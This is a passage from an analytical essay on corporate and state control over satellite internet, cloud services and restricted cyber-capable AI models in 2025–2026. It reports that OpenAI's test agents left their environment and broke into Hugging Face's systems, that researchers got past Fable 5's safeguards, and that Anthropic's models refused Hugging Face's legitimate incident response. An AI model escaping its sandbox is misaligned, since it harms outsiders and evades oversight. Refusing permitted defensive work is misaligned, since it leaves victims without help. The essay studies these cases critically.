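American officials had also become used to asking SpaceX to switch service on or off abroad. Six former senior officials told Reuters that both the Biden and Trump administrations had done so, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine's Starlink Crisis*. Biden's officials, for example, wanted the company to disable terminals that they believed had reached people linked to Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen, and SpaceX switched off at least some of them. This resembles the weaponized interdependence that Farrell and Newman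 describe, except that the officials made requests, whereas a state in full control would have given orders.

Ukraine made its own request in early 2026, after Russian forces began fitting Starlink terminals to their drones in large numbers. Within a week, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, SpaceX had cut the connection of any terminal in Ukraine moving faster than 72 kilometres an hour. Soha's *Nga gặp nguy khi SpaceX và Ukraine đã triển khai* (2026) reports that SpaceX and the Ukrainian government also set up a list of verified terminals, and that those not on it stopped working.

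The Pentagon's intelligence agency told Congress that the loss of thousands of Starlink terminals had weakened Russian forces temporarily but significantly. Ukraine then retook about 400 square kilometres, according to Minval Politika's *Отключили Starlink и фронт посыпался*, which relays Bloomberg's account of the report. Ukrainian drone strikes also contributed. The episode had shown that SpaceX could restrict every terminal in a country within days, and in October somebody used a similar speed limit against Ukraine.

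### The slowdown of October 2026

On the night of 14 October 2026, the satellite network began without warning to disconnect Starshield terminals moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour, and Ukrainian crews began to lose contact with their drones. One soldier told reporters that his battalion first blamed the weather, because its ordinary Starlink terminal was still working. By morning its other Starshield terminals had also failed. Some units lost drones worth millions of dollars, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports. The speed cap also hampered the interceptors that Ukraine uses to shoot down Russian drones.

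Ukraine's defence ministry measured stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour on 24 October, according to IBTimes UK. But on 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said the limit was back along the front line and over Russian-occupied territory. SpaceX told Ars Technica that this was false and nothing had changed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026). IRTAFAX's *Starlink і Starshield частково відновили роботу* summarises a later BBC interview in which Zelensky said service was normal over land Ukraine controlled but still restricted over occupied areas. This left Ukrainian forces less time to stop fast drones.

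The October limits came while Donald Trump, who blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries for high energy prices, was pressing Kyiv to stop them. Musk was also angry about the attacks. Both men had a motive for the limits, and accounts conflict over who acted.

Musk wrote on X that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decided any limits. Three officials, two American and one Western, partly supported him, telling Reuters that the order came from inside the White House but not who there had made the decision, according to The Straits Times. But the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said that Musk had ordered the slowdown, and one claimed that Musk and Trump had discussed it beforehand, according to Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access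 to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributes the decision to Musk, citing people familiar with the matter. A source of the *Telegraph* said that Musk proposed the limits, Trump agreed and the Pentagon carried them out, according to de Wolfe's *Elon Musk 'approached Donald Trump' to throttle Ukraine's Starlink access*.

Trump denied any involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that the problem was that Kyiv needed to meet terms of service (The Korea Times, *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports*, 2026).

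US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Trump had asked Musk to relax the limits, and that Starshield was working more normally shortly after the two men spoke by telephone, according to Antena 3's account of the *Journal*'s report. This is the best clue to who controlled the limits. Trump would not have needed to ask if he had full control of the system, so SpaceX probably had the practical ability to impose and lift the cap, whatever its contract allowed.

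That doesn't clear the White House. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, doubted that Musk would have acted without at least its tacit consent. The *Journal*'s sources also said that SpaceX staff called the White House during the uproar to agree that both sides would say they had coordinated in advance. SpaceX could have pointed to a clear order if one had existed.

Musk has also defended the restrictions by saying that SpaceX had never allowed offensive drone strikes over commercial Starlink, and that Ukraine had exploited a loophole which the company moved to close in November, according to IBTimes Australia's *Senate Democrats Order Elon Musk to Preserve Starlink Records*. Kyiv denies breaking the terms. Musk's argument is partly persuasive for commercial terminals, but it cannot justify limits on Starshield, which SpaceX sells for military use. On 18 November he disputed Zelensky's account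 of which service the restrictions had affected, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026). The experience of the soldier whose Starshield terminals failed while his ordinary one worked is evidence against Musk on that point.

Zelensky compared his search for an answer to ping-pong, with each side sending him to the other. This is a small-scale case of Bovens's problem of many hands. Ukraine depends on the service but has no power to punish SpaceX comparable to that of American politicians. Shaheen and Coons asked the company to preserve its records and answer their questions by 30 November. Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, told Musk that he would find it difficult to keep supporting funding for SpaceX-built government systems without satisfactory answers, according to Hindustan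 Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (2026).

### Microsoft and two customers

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The previous month, the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that the unit was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Before acting, Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence for parts of the story.

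Microsoft made this decision under pressure from journalists and protesting employees, and no government is known to have ordered it. The effect on Unit 8200 seems to have been small. The *Guardian* reported that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, apparently intending to use Amazon's cloud instead. Unlike Ukraine's drone crews, Unit 8200 had time to prepare and another large provider to switch to.

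The other dispute followed Trump's February 2025 sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. That leaves it unclear whether the company or the court closed the account.

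The American government caused the account's closure, whoever carried it out, because American companies risk penalties for serving a person under sanctions. A different Microsoft executive might have handled the matter more gently but would have faced the same law. In the Ukrainian case, by contrast, a different owner of SpaceX might well have changed the outcome.

### The threat to retire Dragon

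SpaceX's Dragon was the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station when Musk threatened to withdraw it. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, had malfunctioned on its first crewed flight in 2024, and its two astronauts came home on a Dragon. On 5 June 2025, after Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. A few hours later, after another user advised him to cool off, he took it back.

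Musk, who controls most of SpaceX's votes, publicly made the threat and withdrew it within a day, and no government was behind either decision. He and Trump both backed away from their threats because SpaceX and the government depended on each other. Carrying out Musk's threat would have cost SpaceX contracts worth billions of dollars and probably led to lawsuits. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that July that Trump's administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that it could not do without most of them.

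### A simple model of leverage

The cases differ mainly in how much withdrawal would hurt the user compared with the supplier. A simple model makes this easier to see, though its numbers are invented for illustration. V is what the service is worth to the user each day. A is the daily worth of the best alternative it can fall back on at once. T is the number of days it needs to switch to a full replacement. If the supplier withdraws without notice, then:

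user's loss = (V − A) × T

The table sets V at 10 and varies the other two quantities.

| User's position | A | T | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alternative, slow switch | 2 | 180 | 1,440 |
| Good alternative, slow switch | 8 | 180 | 360 |
| Poor alternative, fast switch | 2 | 30 | 240 |
| Good alternative, fast switch | 8 | 30 | 60 |

Withdrawal also costs the supplier money. Suppose it earns a profit of 1 a day from the user, the contract has a year left, and the user never returns after being cut off. The supplier then loses 365 in every row. In the top row the user loses about four times as much as the supplier, so a threat to withdraw is frightening. In the bottom row the supplier's loss is six times the user's. Either improvement alone would bring the user's loss below the supplier's.

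A user will pay up to roughly what it would lose without the service, so a provider can use its leverage to raise the price without threatening to withdraw. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it should be paying $25,000 a month per terminal for attack drones using Starlink, rather than the $5,000 or so it had been paying. The Pentagon agreed, which nearly doubled the cost of a $30,000 drone, according to the Reuters report in The Spokesman-Review, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*. Musk called the report false and a Pentagon spokesman called it wrong, but neither explained what was inaccurate. *The Atlantic* has suggested that Musk may likewise be trying to push Ukraine and its allies on to the expensive military service, though this remains a guess about his motives.

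Every day has equal value in the model, but a day's outage during an encirclement can matter more than a month's outage in a quiet winter. Suppliers in the model also care only about profit, but a founder angry about a war may accept losses that an ordinary executive would avoid. The model also leaves out the deference that worries republican theorists.

### Second suppliers for satellites and clouds

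A user can reduce the supplier's leverage by having a better alternative ready or by making it quicker to switch. Users of satellite internet in wartime had made little progress on either by late 2026. The Pentagon office that buys Starshield says it is looking for competitors, but The Spokesman-Review reports that no other company offers a comparable service. European officials have again called for their own military satellite links but concede that they have no workable replacement in the short term, according to Enikos.gr's *Starlink*.

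The nearest European equivalent to Starlink is OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat. It has about 650 satellites, while Starlink has many thousands. Germany has paid for a OneWeb service in Ukraine, but in April 2025 the service connected fewer than a thousand terminals. OneWeb has also found it hard to escape dependence on others. When Russia refused to launch OneWeb's satellites in March 2022, the company had to buy launches from India and from its competitor SpaceX.

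The European Union is planning its own constellation, IRIS², with about 290 satellites. It signed the main contract, worth €10.6 billion, in December 2024 and expects full service around 2030. Until then, EU governments can share capacity on a few existing national satellites through a scheme that began operating in January 2026. These satellites can carry official communications, but they cannot replace the service to tens of thousands of small terminals at the front. In the model, they raise A much more for a foreign ministry than for a drone crew.

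Amazon is also building a large satellite constellation. It would give customers an alternative if they fell out with Musk, but it would not protect them from a US government order, which could bind both companies.

Cloud customers have more options. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets them leave a provider with no more than two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, and from January 2027 it may not charge for switching. But an office that has built software around one company's tools may still have to rewrite it before it can leave. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein took about six months to move some 40,000 mailboxes away from Microsoft, finishing in October 2025, and that project covered only email and calendars.

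European cloud companies hold only about 15 per cent of their home market, according to the analysts Synergy Research. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package that suits an organisation needing mainly documents and email. Amazon opened a separate "sovereign" cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own European staff and systems that can run without a connection to the rest of the company. This makes the service harder to control from Seattle, but the American parent company still owns it and must obey American law.

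### Contracts that forbid withdrawal

A contract can require the supplier to keep the service running, or at least to give notice. In the top row of the table, 90 days' notice would halve the loss to 720, because the service would stay on for half of the time the user needs to switch. Financial penalties make withdrawal more expensive for the supplier, but they are weak protection in a war because compensation arrives long after the battle.

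Microsoft has promised more than most suppliers. In April 2025 it told European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would write this promise into their contracts. It also promised to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it lost in court. These commitments would help against a sudden political order, but Microsoft cannot guarantee that it would win, and a court may not rule in time.

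It is still unknown whether the Starshield contract forbids what happened in October. Himes told Musk that SpaceX might have modified a government contract on its own authority, and the senators asked for the clauses on suspension, speed limits and notice. Even if the contract strictly barred SpaceX from withdrawing the service, Ukraine would be only partly protected, because the contract is with the US government, which could still tell the company to slow the service. Ukraine would need a separate promise from the US government to guard against that.

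Ukraine's current arrangement expires in mid-2027, years before IRIS² is due to be fully in service. Denys Sienik, the country's deputy ambassador in Washington, said in November that nobody had given Kyiv a satisfactory explanation for the October limits. He also said Ukraine wanted to start negotiating a renewal.

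## Deciding who may use a dangerous AI model

Ukraine had Starlink before anyone limited its use. The developer of a powerful AI model, by contrast, can refuse people access from the start on the grounds that the model is too dangerous for general release, and it then has to choose the users itself. This is usually called staged access, which means releasing a model or capability to selected users first and to others later or never.

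The main cases in 2026 concerned computer security, where AI is dual-use. Anthropic and OpenAI each built a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) that they thought was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release without limits. Both companies published long accounts of their decisions, so outsiders can follow the steps, but they have to rely mostly on what the developers wrote.

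### How Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had an early version of its AI model Claude Mythos Preview ready in February 2026. Before letting its staff use the model widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Later tests found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It explained why in the model's *System Card* (2026), a technical document on the model's abilities and risks.

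Outsiders had their best chance to influence Anthropic's decision during testing. Anthropic gave the model to several external groups, including government bodies, and took their findings into account. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the model before the announcement and published its own results.

The hardest test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a simulated company network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was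 not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance. If both versions had a 45 per cent success rate, the newer one would still lead by at least this much in about one comparison in eight. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, which no model had done before. A developer can keep improving a model after outsiders have tested it, so published results may describe a weaker version than the one customers use.

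Anthropic also assessed the model under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that lists the catastrophic risks the company will watch for and the level of capability at which each becomes serious. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by an AI system, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic's specialists write up their findings and collect comments from colleagues, and a company official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

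Anthropic states that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not stem from the policy's requirements, and the risks it assessed under the policy did not include ordinary computer attacks. The company's leaders thought that a general release would be unwise. That speaks well of their judgement, but the policy would not have stopped them from releasing the model generally.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that got access to the model: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use the model only for security work, and Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million of their usage.

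Anthropic used automated filters to monitor the partners for activities ranging from ordinary searches for flaws to work that is almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms. It chose not to block any of these activities automatically, so that defenders could work freely. The arrangement therefore relied on picking trustworthy partners and noticing misuse quickly. Partners use the model over the internet and don't have their own copy, so Anthropic can cut off any that break the terms.

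The company had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but it does not mention any government approving the list of partners.

| Step | Who decided | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Anthropic | Run their own tests if invited, and publish the results |
| Comparing it with a threshold | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Read the reasoning afterwards |
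| Choosing the users | Anthropic | Ask for access, or discuss the model with the company |
| Adding safeguards | Anthropic | Test them if invited |
| Suspending users | Anthropic | Report misuse (in June 2026 the US government went further and forced a suspension of two later models) |

### Who got in, and who did not

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice more fully than the April announcement did. It says that a successful attack on the software of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

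Starting with the software that most people depend on makes sense, but this favours large organisations. A small hospital is unlikely to qualify for access, though it is probably less able than JPMorganChase to defend itself. It benefits indirectly when its suppliers repair the software it uses. Selective access can also distort competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, had Mythos Preview, so a smaller rival without it had to compete against them with weaker tools. The rival could only ask Anthropic to reconsider, unless it had grounds for a competition complaint.

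Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem. In April it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. In October it expanded its own programme, with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

### OpenAI and Astra

In an action plan on cybersecurity, OpenAI argued against both unrestricted release and confining the strongest capabilities to "a small number of selected organizations". But it began by giving only a small group access to its own strongest model.

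Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for cyberattacks, the highest of which is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, all without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

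On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, and the company also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

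On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI also announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. It made both judgments itself, having written the threshold and run most of the tests.

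The framework had some effect, since it led OpenAI to delay a product it wanted to sell for some weeks. But a spokesperson attributed the delay partly to a security incident in July, so it's hard to know how much the framework achieved on its own.

OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but limit its most advanced security abilities to a group of "alpha testers". Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and companies from OpenAI's existing programme for trusted security users. OpenAI said it had chosen people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had picked the most important defenders or its best customers, whereas they could see Anthropic's main partners and argue about that selection.

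Other users got a version that refuses dangerous requests more often. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent is still a lot for an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be:

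1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's filters and account monitoring should catch some of the successful ones. Still, the calculation explains why the company did not rely on refusals alone.

Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for security users, has had two tiers since August, when the company offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for approved businesses that need to carry out authorised attacks, for example to test a client's network. In September, OpenAI said it would bring Astra's advanced abilities to more defenders through Blue. By November, only Red customers could use Astra with fewer refusals, and the company was still working on extending this to Blue, according to OpenAI's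 help page for the programme.

Individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI judges each application on identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security in general. A paid contract does not guarantee approval. These criteria are reasonable, but they are vague enough that two similar firms could get different answers, and the rejected firm would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had treated it unfairly.

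OpenAI told governments about its security models early. In April it briefed US federal agencies, state governments and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. About 50 federal security specialists attended a demonstration in Washington, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Agencies also wanted to use such tools, so the officials best placed to question OpenAI's choices had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

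### Why Fable 5 went offline

In June 2026 the US government overruled a developer's decision about who could use its model. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both models are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

Three days later the government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

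Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute, gives a fuller explanation. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. They used this method to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could do the same. It thought the government had misunderstood the report.

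This account comes from the company that lost access to its customers, and the government may have had concerns it did not share. But an export control was a poor tool for the stated problem, because a criminal in Chicago can misuse a model as easily as one in Minsk, and the order on its face let the American keep using it.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

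Anthropic also promised to give US officials earlier access to important new models and to warn them quickly of serious ways around its safeguards. It continued to consult them about restoring Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. The US government therefore gained some influence over who could use the restricted model, which the company had largely decided for itself in April. Foreign governments whose hospitals or power companies wanted access gained no comparable influence.

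Anthropic faced consequences first, although they come last in Bovens's account of accountability. The company said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but it objected to losing a product used by hundreds of millions of people based on evidence it had received only verbally.

### Rules that the developer can rewrite

Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, less than two months before it announced Mythos Preview. The new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

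A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous models a little later from people who take fewer precautions. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Customers, governments and employees who had relied on the promise could not make the company keep it.

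A developer can also change what its existing rules mean. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns models that could significantly help capable groups make new chemical or biological weapons with effects far worse than COVID-19's. The company admits that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already cross this threshold because they make such groups generally more productive. It says it meant something more demanding, such as constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it will probably revise the text.

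The more demanding reading of the rule may well be better. Experts who tested Mythos Preview found it strong at combining published knowledge but weak at new approaches, and every plan produced in a related trial had critical shortcomings. But when a model meets the letter of a rule, its own developer decides whether to restrict the model or rewrite the rule.

Even a clear deadline can be hard for outsiders to enforce. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on an online forum, argues that the company missed a deadline in its own policy, which required it to discuss how a much more capable model changed its assessment of risk. Anthropic did so on 7 April, after many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Whether it was late depends on when a restricted release counts as a release, and a forum user cannot make the company answer that question. Anthropic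 describes the policy as voluntary and keeps a separate framework for its legal duties.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

Staged access protects people from users whom the developer turns away, but not from the developer's own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

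The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did not publish detailed reports until 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and had no opportunity to inspect OpenAI's precautions. When it tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack, safeguards meant to stop attackers from using the models led them to refuse, because the work looked too much like hacking. Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model instead.

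Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company was protecting outsiders better from its customers than from its own experiments. It paused some training for two weeks, isolated its test environments more strictly and added monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the attack and the early findings about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. These changes should help, but OpenAI chose them, and Hugging Face had no say in whether they were enough.

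Disclosure was slower still after a breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The public learned of the breach only months later. Such a delay prevents every other form of accountability while it lasts. People who depended on the portal could not ask who was responsible or what had gone wrong, and neither a newspaper nor a member of Congress could ask on their behalf, because none of them knew about the breach.

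### The case for letting developers decide

The people who build a new model know it better than anyone outside the company. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. They could change the model, test it again and see its failures in everyday work. A public regulator would have needed time to learn as much, and software makers would have had to wait during that time for a tool that could find flaws in their software.

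Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would almost certainly have been worse than releasing it to 50 organisations. The model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). An open release would have given criminals this ability on the same day as the companies that needed to fix the flaws. By June, the partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported another 6,202, though that number is the model's own estimate.

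Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of security tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic could safely have given everyone the version its partners used, because that version did not automatically block dangerous requests.

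Developers' knowledge of their models is a good reason to let them run the tests and recommend precautions, but a much weaker reason to let them decide alone who gets access. Someone can know how a model behaves without knowing whether a water company should get access before a bank, and the developer has a financial interest in that decision. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales to security customers as a critical source of revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Anthropic's models, were all among its first partners.

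The developers' knowledge has limits too. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. It also acknowledges that its conclusions depend increasingly on subjective judgement, because the model does so well on many of its measurable tests that they are no longer very informative. A public body could set priorities for access and hear complaints from rejected applicants while leaving most of the technical work to the developer. It would have to be quicker than most regulators and give clearer reasons than the US government did in June.

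### How long exclusivity lasts

A developer can choose who has a dangerous capability only until someone else offers it. Commercial rivals may do so quickly. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview. AISI published that result in May, little more than a month after Anthropic's announcement. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

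A second supplier helps applicants whom the first has refused, but private companies still choose who the users are. Competition may also loosen the restrictions, since a developer that turns away too many customers will lose them to a less strict one. Anthropic retreated from its pledge to pause for a similar competitive reason.

Open-weight models have a larger effect, because anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the best closed models, and AISI estimated four to seven months on security tasks. At that pace, an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, would appear between August and November 2026. One equal to Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, would appear between January and April 2027. These dates are rough, since an unusually large advance may take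 longer to copy.

Whether defenders have four months or seven before attackers get an equally good tool can matter greatly. Suppose that software makers have 10,000 serious flaws to repair and can repair 1,500 a month, a rate invented for illustration. They would still have 4,000 left after four months but would finish within seven. Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them, so restricted access achieves little unless someone pays for that work before attackers catch up.

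A short lag does not end private control, because the leading developers keep moving. AISI estimated in February that the length of security tasks that AI models can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, leads of four and seven months are worth:

2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8

2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

The best closed model could then handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open-weight model could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's trend, so the real lead may be larger. Companies lose exclusive control of each capability within months, but by then they have a more advanced one.

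If open models lagged less behind closed ones, the developers of closed models would lose more of their power over users. Nobody can raise the price of a model that a hospital already runs on its own machines, or withdraw it during an emergency. Hugging Face could use an open model when closed ones refused. But an extortion gang gains the same independence, because no developer monitors its requests or suspends its account, and it can retrain the model to stop refusing. The hospital's patients would depend less on the goodwill of Anthropic or OpenAI, but they would be more exposed to criminals whom courts are unlikely to reach.

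Diffusion also takes away the state's power to stop a release. The US government got Fable 5 switched off on the day it sent the order. But Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic found could reproduce the Amazon demonstration, is a Chinese open-weight model, and no government could have recalled the copies.

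## When a company refuses a government's terms: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The June order that took Fable 5 offline was the US government's second clash with Anthropic in 2026. The first, which was still in the courts in late November, began when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The government responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Two courts have reviewed that response on much the same facts and reached opposite results.

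Most of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The lawsuit forced the government to hand over its internal record, including months of emails that would normally have stayed private.

### Two prohibitions in Claude's terms

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the public ones, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon does not seem to have objected at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025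 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The prohibitions existed only as written terms. Anthropic delivered a finished model, which the Pentagon and its contractors tested and then ran on their own systems. The company could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off, whereas SpaceX could slow Ukraine's terminals overnight. If an office had used Claude to spy on Americans, Anthropic might never have found out.

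In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted to replace all of Anthropic's restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

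Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the limits on surveillance and weapons. He thought AI made possible new kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could be grave. A developer is well placed to make the argument about reliability, though it may stop applying as models improve. The argument about surveillance concerns what a state should be able to do to its citizens, and a developer has no special expertise in that question.

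Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use as a supplier and the second that the government needs its product.

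Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Punishment before the deadline

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him that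 power.

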